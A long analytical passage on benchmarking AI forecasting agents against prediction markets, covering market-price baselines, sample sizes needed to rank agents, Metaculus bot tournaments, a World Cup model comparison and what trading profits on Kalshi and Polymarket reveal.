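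*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, uses ForecastBench to measure how much information models' forecasts add to the market price. It fits one formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that uses both the price and the model's forecast. The added information is the improvement in log score from the first formula to the second. Even random numbers in place of the forecast would improve the fit by about 1/(2N) per question, where N is the number of questions, so the preprint subtracts that amount. This correction removes about three quarters of the models' apparent contribution.

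Over 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the institute's runs of leading models added an average of 0.0012 to the log score per question, and newer models added no more than older ones. The 23 superforecasters who had answered enough questions added about 0.091. If the price is already well calibrated, these gains are roughly the rates at which a Kelly bettor could grow a bankroll by combining the forecasts with the price, or about 9% per question with the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.1% with the models', before fees.

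The human figure is much less certain than the contrast suggests because it comes from a single round with 56 market questions. On those same questions, the preprint reports a gap of 0.087 between people and models, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.177.

The superforecasters also seem to have had later news than the market price they were compared with. The preprint reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the market on their questions, while Dominus reports 0.100 for the deadline price on almost the same set. The most likely explanation is that the preprint used the price from ten days before the deadline. The superforecasters beat the preprint's price by 0.044 and the deadline price by 0.017, so more than half of the 0.044 edge may reflect ten extra days of news.

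The finding about models is narrower than the preprint's title implies, because it concerns the institute's own runs with fairly simple prompts. Systems from outside teams, many of which search the web, added about 0.004 per question. This is more than three times as much as the institute's runs added, but the advantage almost disappears when the best round is excluded.

Models appear to add information in at least one kind of market. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studies contracts on whether particular words will come up in a company's earnings call. It gave a model relevant documents, asked it to reassess the market price, and combined its answer with that price. The combined forecasts were better than the price alone, with the largest gains when the market was uncertain. This does not contradict the weak results elsewhere, because it was a backtest on specialised questions where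 reading a lot of text is a natural advantage.

### Remedies

One remedy is to hide the price, as the institute does on its Baseline leaderboard. Bastani and colleagues found that scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year there, compared with 0.015 in the Tournament, where copying had obscured the progress. But a model without prices or search has to rely on old knowledge, and few people would use a forecasting agent that way. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave models only the wording of settled Polymarket questions. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, slightly better than the score of about 0.216 from always giving the overall share of Yes outcomes. Even these scores may overstate the models' forecasting ability, since three of the four had training cutoffs after the test period began and could have remembered some answers.

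Hiding the price is difficult once an agent can search. Bastani and colleagues expect more capable models to look for relevant markets without being told to. Organisers can block the exchanges' websites, but news articles also quote market odds, and an agent could just as easily use bookmakers' odds or another exchange's price. A more reliable method is to test every agent on the same news reports twice, first with prices removed and then with the market price included. The first score shows how well the agent forecasts from evidence, and the second shows how well it uses an existing forecast. Prophet Arena's four-way comparison is close to this design, but it needs current models and far more than 100 events.

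If agents answer the same questions, scoring them by their edge over the market doesn't change their ranking. In ForecastBench's July 2024 round, according to *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, the market scored 0.069 and beat all 130 model set-ups. The set-up with the best edge was a version of GPT-4o with the market price in its prompt, and 14 of the top 15 had the price too. Ranking by edge would still have put the agents that copied the price first. But because an edge of zero means matching the market, readers could have seen from the edge scores that every set-up had lost to it.

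Publishing the score for copying the market price, as Dominus recommends, takes little effort and gives any scale the same zero point. A reader who sees a model's 68.1 next to a baseline of 70.93 knows that the model would have done better to repeat the price. Organisers should base this baseline on the best price an agent could have obtained, which for an agent with web access is the price when it submits. They also have to recalculate it when the pool of questions changes. On ForecastBench, the baseline for the deadline price fell from 76.31 in April 2026 to 72.26 in August.

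The preprint's measure of added information is the most direct test of whether a model's forecasts contain information that the market price lacks, but it is too noisy to rank individual agents. When the questions were split randomly in two and the models were ranked on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score. The measure is useful for groups of models with thousands of forecasts between them, and the preprint sensibly recommends reporting it alongside the Brier score.

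### Which skill is worth testing?

Using a public forecast well is a skill. A person who wants the most accurate probability should look at the market, and a superforecaster who decides that a price is about right may have checked it carefully first. The institute's own models had the price, yet their forecasts were less accurate than the price on average, so knowing when to leave it alone is evidently not trivial. An agent that finds the price and changes it only with good reason is a good product for a customer who needs an accurate probability.

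A trader or government department that already follows Polymarket gains nothing from an agent that copies the price, and would pay only for the information the agent adds. Organisers who want to measure that added information should include more questions on which the market is uncertain, because even a perfect forecast scores barely better than a price that is already near the right answer.

Many of the most useful forecasts concern events that nobody trades, such as whether a supplier will deliver on time or whether a new regulation will have its intended effect. An agent that only copies market prices can't forecast these events, and a high score on market questions is little evidence of how well an agent would forecast them. ForecastBench's dataset questions have no price to copy, and by July 2026, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on them in the institute's preliminary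 results. But those questions are mostly about whether a published figure will rise or fall, so they leave out the one-off events for which people most need judgement.

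## How many resolved questions does it take to rank agents?

If an agent gives an event a 70% chance and the event does not happen, that single outcome is not enough to tell whether the agent was wrong, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten.

An agent that knows more than the market will still regularly lose to it on individual questions. Suppose a contract costs $0.60 and the agent correctly puts the chance of the event at 70%. Its edge over the market is +0.07 if the event happens and −0.13 if it does not, so it loses on 30% of such questions and has an average edge of only 0.01. After 100 unrelated questions of this kind, it still has about a 12% chance of trailing the market.

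### The sample size for a given edge

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov work out how many questions Foresight Arena needs. For a market price m, a forecast p and an outcome x of 1 or 0, multiplying out the squares gives

edge = (m − x)² − (p − x)² = m² − p² − 2x(m − p).

Only the outcome, x, is uncertain. If the true chance of a yes is q, x has a variance of q(1 − q), so the edge has a variance of 4(m − p)²q(1 − q). For an event with an even chance and an agent whose forecast is 15 percentage points from the price, the edge has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question. The average edge over n unrelated questions has a standard deviation of 0.15/√n, called the standard error.

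Organisers then need a rule for deciding that an agent beats the market. If they require an average edge of at least 1.645 standard errors, an agent with no edge will pass only 5% of the time. They also want an agent with a real edge to pass most of the time, and the chance that it does is the test's power. For 80% power, the true edge has to be another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.487 in total. Setting the edge equal to 2.487 × 0.15/√n and solving for n gives

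n ≈ 0.139/edge².

Detecting an edge of 0.02 therefore takes about 350 predictions, an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400, and an edge of 0.005 takes more than 5,500. At seven contracts a round, that means 50, 199 and 796 rounds.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect agents to have edges of only 0.01 to 0.03 over Polymarket's busiest contracts. They recommend at least 20 rounds, or 140 predictions, before ranking agents. By their formula, 140 predictions give 80% power only for an edge of about 0.03, so most of the agents they expect to see would need a much longer test.

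The number of questions needed rises fourfold, from 350 to 1,400, if the agent with the smaller edge still differs from the price by 15 points but is right less often. An agent that always knows the true probability can earn an edge of 0.01 by differing from the price by 10 points. Its scores are less noisy, so about 620 questions are enough.

The same formula applies to two agents if the second agent's forecast replaces the market price. Separating agents whose forecasts are typically 15 points apart and whose Brier scores differ by 0.01 again takes about 1,400 questions. A leaderboard makes many such comparisons at once, so it is more likely that some agent will look good by luck. If twenty agents with no edge over the market each answered 350 questions, and their luck was unrelated, the luckiest would appear to beat the market's Brier score by about 0.015.

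### Related questions

These calculations assume that the questions are unrelated. But an agent that overrates one party before an election will probably be wrong about the presidency, the Senate and several states at once, even if it reports its beliefs honestly.

Suppose a test asks k questions about each event, and the agent's edges on any two questions about the same event have correlation ρ. The variance of its average edge is then 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be with unrelated questions. With ten questions per event and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 3.7, so 350 questions are as informative as 350/3.7 ≈ 95 unrelated ones. The smallest edge the test can detect with 80% power rises from 0.02 to almost 0.04.

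Asking more questions about the same events adds little information. Ten questions about one event give as much information as 2.7 unrelated questions, twenty give as much as 3.0, and no number of them gives more than 1/0.3, or 3.3. Organisers who want a more precise ranking have to cover more events.

They also have to calculate the margin of error by event. One method is to draw many random samples of whole events from the results, with repeats allowed, and measure how much the average varies across samples. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend this kind of correction for rounds with several contracts on one election. Metaculus instead gives related questions less weight in its bot tournaments.

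### Metaculus's bots and professionals

Metaculus has compared AI agents with professional forecasters in six seasons of FutureEval tournaments since mid-2024. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the season from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later, so the bots had to run unattended. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus chose for their records on its site, answered a random third of the questions. They had three days for each one and could read and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots.

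The main result compares two teams. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot cannot get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is then

100 × ln(b/h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened. If the bots put an event at 60% and the professionals put it at 66%, the bots score −9.5 if it happens and +16.3 if it does not. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did.

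| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer interval is an estimate from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.

Over the first four seasons, the bots' average score rose slightly in late 2024 and then fell for half a year. But all four intervals include −15, and Metaculus points out that the bots' true score could have been −15 throughout.

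The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is 18.8 points, about four times its standard error, which is much too large to be luck. The spring interval is also less than half as wide as the one before it, although the number of shared questions hardly changed (99, up from 93). This is probably because the bots' forecasts had moved closer to the professionals', which reduces the noise in the comparison.

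### What a statistical tie shows

The summer interval is consistent with the bots typically giving the outcome anywhere from 6% less probability than the professionals to 6% more. This rules out a gap like the one in 2025, but does not show which team is better now. The p-value of 0.935 is not the probability that the two teams are equally accurate.

To show that two teams are about equal, organisers should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. With a limit of 5 points either way, the spring result would pass and the summer result would fail, even though the summer average is closer to zero.

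Confirming a gap as small as the one in spring would take far more questions than Metaculus asks in a season. At spring's level of noise, a test would need about 1,300 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points. Metaculus would take thirteen seasons to ask that many, and by then developers would have replaced every model in the test.

Counting wins would have led to a different conclusion. In spring the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each side were equally likely to win each question. But the bots' wins were often larger, and a team can win most questions without being more accurate. If events each have a 90% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 95% while another says 90%, the first wins nine times out of ten but has the worse average score, because its rare losses are much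 larger than its wins.

The overall average also combines different kinds of question. In spring the bots scored −2.51 on yes/no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numerical questions. Prediction-market contracts are yes/no, so the first score is the most relevant to them, although it comes from only 63 questions. Some of the advantage on numerical questions may have come from formatting. When the answer had to be a whole number, bots could assign no probability to fractions, which is hard for people to do in the interface where they draw forecasts by hand. Metaculus changed the format of these questions when it discovered the problem.

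The result also depends on which bots make up the team. When Wilson combined all 274 of the summer's bots, they scored −12.08. The best ten were level with the professionals, but a typical bot was well behind. Professionals took the top four places in a ranking of individuals and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

### The Metaculus Cup

AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and bots, according to the news agency AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won the Cup before. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) cites the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans.

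The Cup result is compatible with professionals taking the top four places in FutureEval that summer, because the contests differ. Anyone can enter the Cup, and most entrants take part casually. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the spring Cup had 1,130 human entrants, but only about 54 forecasters answered more than three quarters of the questions. The Cup also ranks individuals, and when dozens of good forecasters have similar skill, luck usually helps determine which of them wins.

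The standings changed late in the season. On 20 August, de Neufville recorded a bot in first place with 661 points and people in second and third with 621 and 588. By the end, an AI system had also taken second place. He compares such results to exhibition matches, which seems right. The strongest evidence of the bots' skill in the August table was that they held five of the top ten places, because luck is less likely to lift five bots than one. The best bots clearly belong among the leading entrants, but the Cup doesn't reliably show whether the winner is the best forecaster.

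### Four models at the World Cup

Agents that make nearly the same forecasts are especially hard to rank. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four models on all 104 matches. About a day before each match, every model searched the web and gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw after 90 minutes. The paper compared these with the probabilities implied by bookmakers' odds. Its Brier score adds up the squared errors on all three results, so it runs from 0 to 2.

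| Forecaster | Correct picks | Brier score, all 104 matches | Group stage (72) | Knockout rounds (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 68.3% | 0.4688 | 0.486 | 0.431 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.4705 | 0.489 | 0.428 |
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.4706 | 0.491 | 0.425 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.3% | 0.4729 | 0.493 | 0.429 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.4828 | 0.485 | 0.477 |

All four models picked the same favourite in 92% of the matches, so only the other eight matches could separate them by accuracy. The best and worst models differed by three correct picks. When all four agreed, their pick was wrong about a third of the time, and averaging their forecasts can't correct a mistake they all make.

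None of the models beat the market's Brier score over the whole tournament. The odds were mostly opening prices from one bookmaker, so the models probably had the advantage of later news. But the market's lead over Claude was only 0.0017, and on the logarithmic score Claude and Grok were slightly ahead of the market. If a model's and the market's estimates of a team's chances typically differed by three percentage points, confirming a lead that small would take more than 5,000 matches.

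In Ding and colleagues' figures, Gemini was narrowly ahead of the market in the group stage and the other three models were ahead of it in the knockout rounds, although they write that the market led in both phases of the tournament. Gemini had the best Brier score of the four models in the group stage, so a ranking made after those 72 matches would have put it first, but it had by far the worst score in the knockout rounds and finished last.

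The tournament's results also happened to favour bold forecasts. Teams that the market gave around a 62% chance of winning won 78% of the time, so a model that exaggerated every favourite's chances might well have topped the table. The same model could just as easily score badly at the next World Cup.

### Model or scaffolding?

A bot tournament ranks a model together with its scaffolding, which is everything a developer builds around the model, such as its prompts, its search tools and its method of combining several forecasts (an ensemble). FutureEval lets developers change their bots during a season, so a bot's final score may cover several versions of it.

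To compare models alone, Metaculus runs 65 bots of its own with the same prompt. In spring the best bot used GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, a setting that makes the model think longer before it answers. It scored 11.3 points per question, with a 95% interval of 7.2 to 15.5. Zero is the group's average. The runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 8.9, and 297 questions are too few to separate the two. With standard reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 scored 4.6. That drop is larger than the gap between first and twelfth place, so a model's rank can depend heavily on one setting.

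Metaculus tested eight models at a lower and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher one. If the setting made no difference, this would happen once in 256 tries, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because all the models answered the same questions. Repeating a comparison across several models can reveal an effect that is hard to confirm with one.

Giving every model the same prompt may still favor some of them, as Metaculus acknowledges. The software around the model matters too, as the results for open-weight models in FutureSim showed.

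*AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In fall 2025, the top five bots from outside developers beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question, while new models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing the lead by the monthly improvement gives a range of six to twelve months. This range is probably too high for typical scaffolding because it covers only bots that finished at the top.

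Metaculus's plain bots have also fallen in the rankings, which Metaculus takes as a sign that scaffolding now matters more. Its best plain bot came 2nd of 96 in Q2 2025, 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. However, the last two results are both just outside the top tenth of the field, so the plain bots' relative position did not fall between those seasons. The spring comparison was also uneven, because nine of the ten best-placed outside developers who answered a survey were using GPT-5.4, whereas Metaculus's best bot used the older GPT-5.1 all season. Part of the apparent benefit of better scaffolding therefore came from using a newer model.

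Identifying which parts of the scaffolding help is even harder. For the spring season, Metaculus compared 33 features of about 42 bots with the bots' scores. Four features had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after a correction for the number of features tested.

Some earlier findings also did not reappear. Among prize winners in fall 2025, avoiding forecasts near 0% or 100% correlated with better scores (0.48), as did calculating base rates carefully (0.38). In spring, across all the bots in the analysis, the correlations were −0.03 and 0.02. The two groups are not directly comparable, but a developer would be unwise to rely on either feature.

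Metaculus also found no clear winner among search services when it gave the same model, DeepSeek-R1, eleven different search set-ups. The best set-up scored 3.5 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 9.0, so the test could easily have missed a difference of several points. In Tao and colleagues' test, by contrast, the search service mattered more than the model.

A researcher who wants to know which model forecasts best should run every model in several scaffolds, so that each model's average doesn't depend on how well one scaffold happens to suit it. Five models in five scaffolds make 25 agents, but all 25 would answer the same questions, so the researcher would still need just as many events.

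## What does trading profit measure when few people are trading?

A trading agent can profit only from offers that other people have posted. In a market with little liquidity, even an excellent forecast may be worth only a few dollars.

### What a forecast can earn from an order book

Suppose traders are offering 100 Yes contracts at $0.50, 100 at $0.55 and 100 at $0.62, and an agent believes the event has a 58% chance of happening. It expects to make 8 cents on each of the first hundred contracts and 3 cents on each of the second hundred, or $11 in total. It should stop there, because it would expect to lose 4 cents on each of the last hundred, cutting its expected profit to $7.

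Those 200 contracts cost $105, but would have cost $100 at the best price of $0.50. The extra $5 is slippage, which Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) define in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* as the cost of a trade minus what the whole trade would have cost at the starting price.

Percentage return also depends on the size of the account. An expected profit of $11 is a 5.5% return for an agent with $200 and 0.11% for one with $10,000.

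Fees reduce the profit further. Kalshi's fee for takers, who accept an offer already in the order book, is 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract at a price of P. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) puts the fee for makers, who post an offer and wait, at a quarter of that. The taker's fee on this purchase is about $3.49, which leaves an expected profit of about $7.51. An agent that put the chance at 56% should not buy the second hundred, because its expected gain of 1 cent per contract would be less than the fee of 1.7 cents.

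The spread is a cost for an agent that wants to sell before the event. If the best bid is 46 cents, the agent can get back at most $92 of the $105 it has just spent.

The agent could avoid the spread by posting its own bid at 46 cents. In Bürgi and colleagues' model of Kalshi, about 60% of such orders fill. If this one has the same chance, the agent expects to make about 7 cents per contract by posting, compared with 6.25 cents after fees by buying immediately at 50. But a bid is most likely to fill just after bad news has made it too high, so the agent would have to watch the market and cancel quickly.

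A purchase also ties up money until the event. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, rank possible trades by their expected return per 30 days,

(p/m − 1) × 30/T,

where p is the forecast, m is the price and T is the number of days until resolution. The first hundred contracts in the example have an expected return of 16% before fees. That is 48% a month if the event is ten days away, but only 1.6% a month if it is 300 days away. Ranking trades this way makes sense for a trader, but it steers agents away from long-range questions. If a contract is still open when the test ends, organisers usually value it at the market price, so an agent that was right when the market was wrong gets no credit until other traders change their minds.

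### Prediction Arena's results

All six models that traded real money on Kalshi in Prediction Arena made a loss. Each started with $10,000, and after 57 days their returns ranged from −16.0% to −30.8%. The returns after 14 February in this table are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' other figures.

| Model | Kalshi, to 14 February | Kalshi, after 14 February | Kalshi, all 57 days | Kalshi positions won at settlement | Polymarket, 9 February to 9 March |
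|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.09% (95 trades) |
| Grok 4.20 | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.85% (18 trades) |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.42% (127 trades) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.68% (86 trades) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.81% (155 trades) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0.00% (no trades) |

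Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's returns depend mainly on the accuracy of its first trade in a market. But the ranking after 14 February was nearly the reverse of the ranking before it. The two models with the largest losses in the first period had the smallest in the second, and Grok 4.20 fell from first place to fifth. One reason may be that some models traded less later on and so had fewer chances to lose money.

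Although the Kalshi test included 29 series, weather contracts made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test was largely a weather-forecasting benchmark. Contracts on the same day's weather tend to win or lose together. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February after 17 days of correct predictions about weather and financial markets. Five days later, it lost 9% of its account in about five hours when several related positions settled against it. If the test had ended on 6 February, the main result would have been that an AI agent beat the market.

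Most trades did not depend on how the event turned out. Agents were told in their instructions that they could also profit by trading price movements, and they closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement.

On Polymarket, the same six models lost an average of only 1.1% between 9 February and 9 March, compared with a reported 22.6% on Kalshi. The Kalshi figure looks too large. The six Kalshi accounts had lost an average of 13.8% since the test began by 14 February, and 24.0% by 9 March. A 22.6% loss since 9 February would mean they lost only about 2% in the first four weeks of the test and then 12% in the next five days. That seems unlikely, because Gemini 3 Pro's account had been falling steadily since its second day. From 14 February to 9 March, the average loss on Kalshi was about 11%, which is still far worse than on Polymarket.

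That gap does not show that the models forecast better on Polymarket. They chose from the whole exchange there instead of a fixed list, and made only 481 trades, compared with 2,916 on Kalshi over the longer period. An agent that leaves most of its $10,000 in cash will have a return close to zero however accurate its forecasts are, and the average includes one model that never traded. Zhang and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the models' choice of markets from that of possible differences in how the two exchanges price contracts.

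The study highlights Grok 4.20's 71.4% win rate on Polymarket, the highest it recorded. Grok 4.20 made only 18 trades, and the rate counts only settled positions, so it must have won either 5 of 7 or 10 of 14. A trader with an even chance on each position would do at least that well 23% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. A win rate is also hard to interpret without the prices paid. Someone who buys contracts at 80 cents and wins 71% of the time loses money, and Grok 4.20's account did fall by 1.85%.

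### Simulated trades and replays

Four newer models traded simulated money in Prediction Arena for three days. The exchanges often rejected orders from the first six models because nobody was offering contracts at the price the models wanted, but simulated orders always went through. In the earlier example, a simulator that filled an order for 300 contracts at the best price of $0.50 would give the agent an expected profit of $24, more than twice the $11 actually available. Simulated purchases also leave the offers in place, so ten agents can all "buy" the same hundred contracts.

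The best simulated result was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6.02% gain on Polymarket, and the worst was Claude Opus 4.6's 10.06% loss. Zhang and colleagues warn that three days is too short a period to draw conclusions from either result.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran a longer test, in which 21 models managed portfolios of US shares and Polymarket contracts for 50 days using live prices. Models that ranked highly on LMArena, where people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer, did not reliably get better returns.

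A replay of recorded order books is more realistic than a simulator that fills every order. In January 2026, Arora and Malpani recorded the offers and trades in four sets of Kalshi contracts on the price of Bitcoin, New York's temperature and two American football contests. Their program lets an agent buy only what was on offer at the time, charges fees, and queues the agent's posted orders behind existing ones. Each agent started each replay with $1,000.

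GPT-4.1 nano, a small and fairly old model, lost 2.77% overall. An agent that traded at random lost 0.13%, and a simple rule that bought after unusual price falls and sold after unusual rises gained 1.67%. The language model lost more than the random agent because it traded 2,077 contracts, while the random agent traded only 83. Its loss per contract was slightly smaller, at 5.3 cents compared with 6.2 cents. The simple rule made 96% of its profit on Bitcoin, so its success depends on a single volatile day and a half.

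Replays still leave things out. Arora and Malpani don't model delays, or how other traders would have reacted to the agent's orders.

### The same forecasts can make or lose money

Wang and colleagues found that the same forecasts could make or lose money depending on the trading rule. They took the forecasts their agent had made while trading on Polymarket and calculated what five rules would have earned from them. Betting $10 on every contract the agent considered underpriced lost 10.7%. Betting more when the agent disagreed more with the market lost 55.5%. The rule they had designed, which dropped doubtful trades and limited the size of the rest, gained 15.9%.

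The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Even on the trades that the winning rule kept, the score was 0.258. A reader who saw only the 15.9% profit would have thought the agent could forecast. The profit is also weak evidence for the trading rule, because it comes from 42 trades, some on contracts that were still open. In live trading, the agent had made $53.92 over 20 predictions.

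Gu and colleagues prove that an agent with a better expected score than the market can always turn that advantage into an expected profit, if the market is liquid enough. For the Brier score, it should buy a number of contracts proportional to the gap between its forecast and the price. Let m be the price, p the forecast and q the true chance. Buying 2(p − m) Yes contracts, or No contracts if that number is negative, earns on average

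2(p − m)(q − m) = [(m − q)² − (p − q)²] + (p − m)²

before slippage and fees. The part in square brackets is the agent's expected edge over the market, and (p − m)² can't be negative, so an agent with a positive edge makes money.

Wang and colleagues' 55.5% loss does not contradict this guarantee, which does not apply if their forecasts were worse than the market's, as they probably were. They also bet dollars in proportion to the disagreement between forecast and price, whereas Gu and colleagues bought contracts in proportion to it. A dollar buys ten times as many contracts at 5 cents as at 50, so Wang and colleagues' method bets far more heavily on unlikely events.

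Under other betting rules, an agent can lose money even when its forecast is better than the market's. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, an event has three possible outcomes with true chances of 5%, 10% and 85%. The market prices them at 10, 89 and 1 cents, and the agent forecasts 61%, 39% and 0%. Both are badly wrong, but the agent has the better Brier score. If the agent bets only on the outcome where it disagrees most with the market, it pays 10 cents for a contract with an expected payout of 5 cents.

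Gu and colleagues also traded $200 of real money on Kalshi for 26 days, placing 236 orders in 129 markets. They made 80.33%, or 24.2% without the three best and three worst trades. This is encouraging, and one of the few later results with real money, but those six trades strongly affected the return. Orders from a $200 account are also rarely too large to fill at the best price, so the return is weak evidence of what the same agent would earn with $10,000. One of the paper's authors works for Kalshi's research group.

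### Where the money goes

Most contracts attract little money. Bürgi and colleagues ranked 46,282 Kalshi contracts by the total staked on each, excluding those with less than $1,000. The median was $8,982, while the top tenth averaged $526,245 and accounted for about 85% of all the money.

Election markets are just as uneven. According to Radde, presidential contracts accounted for about $8.0 billion of the $8.5 billion traded on the 2024 US elections, while contracts on that year's governors' races drew $4.4 million. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) counted 7,466 markets on the 2026 congressional races and found that 87% held under $10,000 in August. Four races took most of the money, and ten accounts did 17% of the congressional trading on Polymarket.

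Even fairly busy markets can depend on a few traders. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) measures how concentrated trading was in the 1,000 Polymarket markets with the highest volume. In the markets with the most attention, trading was about as concentrated as if 75 traders had each done an equal share. In those with less attention, the equivalent number was between 10 and 23.

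### Are thin markets less accurate?

There is only weak evidence that prices are better where more money is at stake. When Bürgi and colleagues divided Kalshi contracts into five groups by trading volume, every group showed favourite–longshot bias, in which unlikely events are overpriced and likely ones slightly underpriced. They estimated that a buyer of a 5-cent contract lost about 2.2 cents on average in the quietest fifth of markets and 1.5 cents in the busiest. Apart from the quietest group, they found no sign that more trading made prices more accurate.

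In *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election*, Clinton and Huang (2025) studied more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of the markets on PredictIt, an older exchange that limits stakes, predicted the outcome better than chance. The figures for Kalshi and Polymarket, where traders can bet far more, were 78% and 67%. The gap may partly reflect which races each exchange listed. A bigger problem for evaluations is that identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, so an agent's edge over the market can depend on which exchange's prices the organisers use.

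*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that accuracy on Kalshi and Polymarket also varies with the subject and the time left until resolution. Political prices tend to be too close to 50%. On Kalshi, large political trades were associated with more of this distortion, though one would expect less if big traders were correcting the price.

None of these results shows that the thinnest markets are accurate. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* classed 68.2% of the markets it could assess as well calibrated a week before they ended, using a standard that allowed prices to be off by up to 25 percentage points. But it covered only the 1,000 busiest markets, and it describes its result as applying to deep markets rather than the whole platform.

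### Profiting from the bias

Because of the favourite–longshot bias, a trader without any skill should expect to lose money on Kalshi. If a 5-cent Yes contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% on average, while buyers of the matching No contract at 95 cents gain only 2.1%. Someone who puts a dollar on each side therefore loses about 19% of the total. In Bürgi and colleagues' data, the average contract lost about 20%, with takers losing 31.46% and makers 9.64%.

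Organisers of trading tests should therefore run a random trader alongside the AI agents, as Arora and Malpani did. Prediction Arena had none, so it is hard to say how much of its agents' losses came from bad forecasts. The averages from Bürgi and colleagues cannot replace this comparison, because they are percentages of the money staked, while Prediction Arena reports percentages of the whole account.

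An agent can also profit from the bias without knowing anything about the events. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, often within days. The standard deviation of returns was 33%, so confirming a 2.6% gain would take about 1,000 unrelated contracts. The opportunity may be shrinking, since the bias was less than half as strong in early 2025 as in 2024.

### What profit adds to a Brier score

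Zhang and colleagues argue that profit is a stricter test of forecasting than accuracy because an agent has to be right where the crowd is wrong. In their view, winning on a contract bought at 99 cents shows almost nothing, while winning on one bought at 20 cents shows real insight. But a single win at 20 cents is weak evidence, since it would happen one time in five if the price were right. A long record of such wins would be impressive.

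A different argument for measuring profit comes from Gu and colleagues' formula, in which an agent's expected profit is its edge plus its squared disagreement with the market. Profit can therefore show that forecasts contain useful information even when they are too extreme to beat the market's Brier score.

Trading profit can also reveal an agent's edge over the market with fewer questions than a Brier score needs. Suppose an agent correctly puts many unrelated events at 58% when their prices are all $0.50, and buys one contract on each. With the usual 80% power, it takes about 235 bets to show that the agent makes a profit before fees, compared with about 940 questions to show that its Brier score is better than the market's. But fees raise the number of bets to about 390, and the agents in Prediction Arena settled only about 117 positions each, many of which depended on the same weather.

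By the same formula, an agent that adds random errors to the market price has a negative edge, but the errors cancel out in its profits and it breaks even before costs. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov simulated two such agents and similarly say that profit would not reveal the way in which the agents' forecasts were worse than the market's.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Brier score in its tests because profit mixes forecasting with position sizing, timing and appetite for risk. This seems the stronger argument when the aim is to rank forecasters. Wang and colleagues got returns ranging from a 55.5% loss to a 15.9% gain from one set of forecasts, a much wider range than the gap between the six models on Kalshi. A company that wants to run a trading agent should still look at profit, since it needs the whole system to work. Organisers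 can serve both purposes by recording a probability before every trade and scoring it separately.

### Stories of large gains

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes him, and the claim may well be true. But people whose bots lost money rarely talk about it at conferences, so a success story like this one doesn't show how often such bots make a profit.

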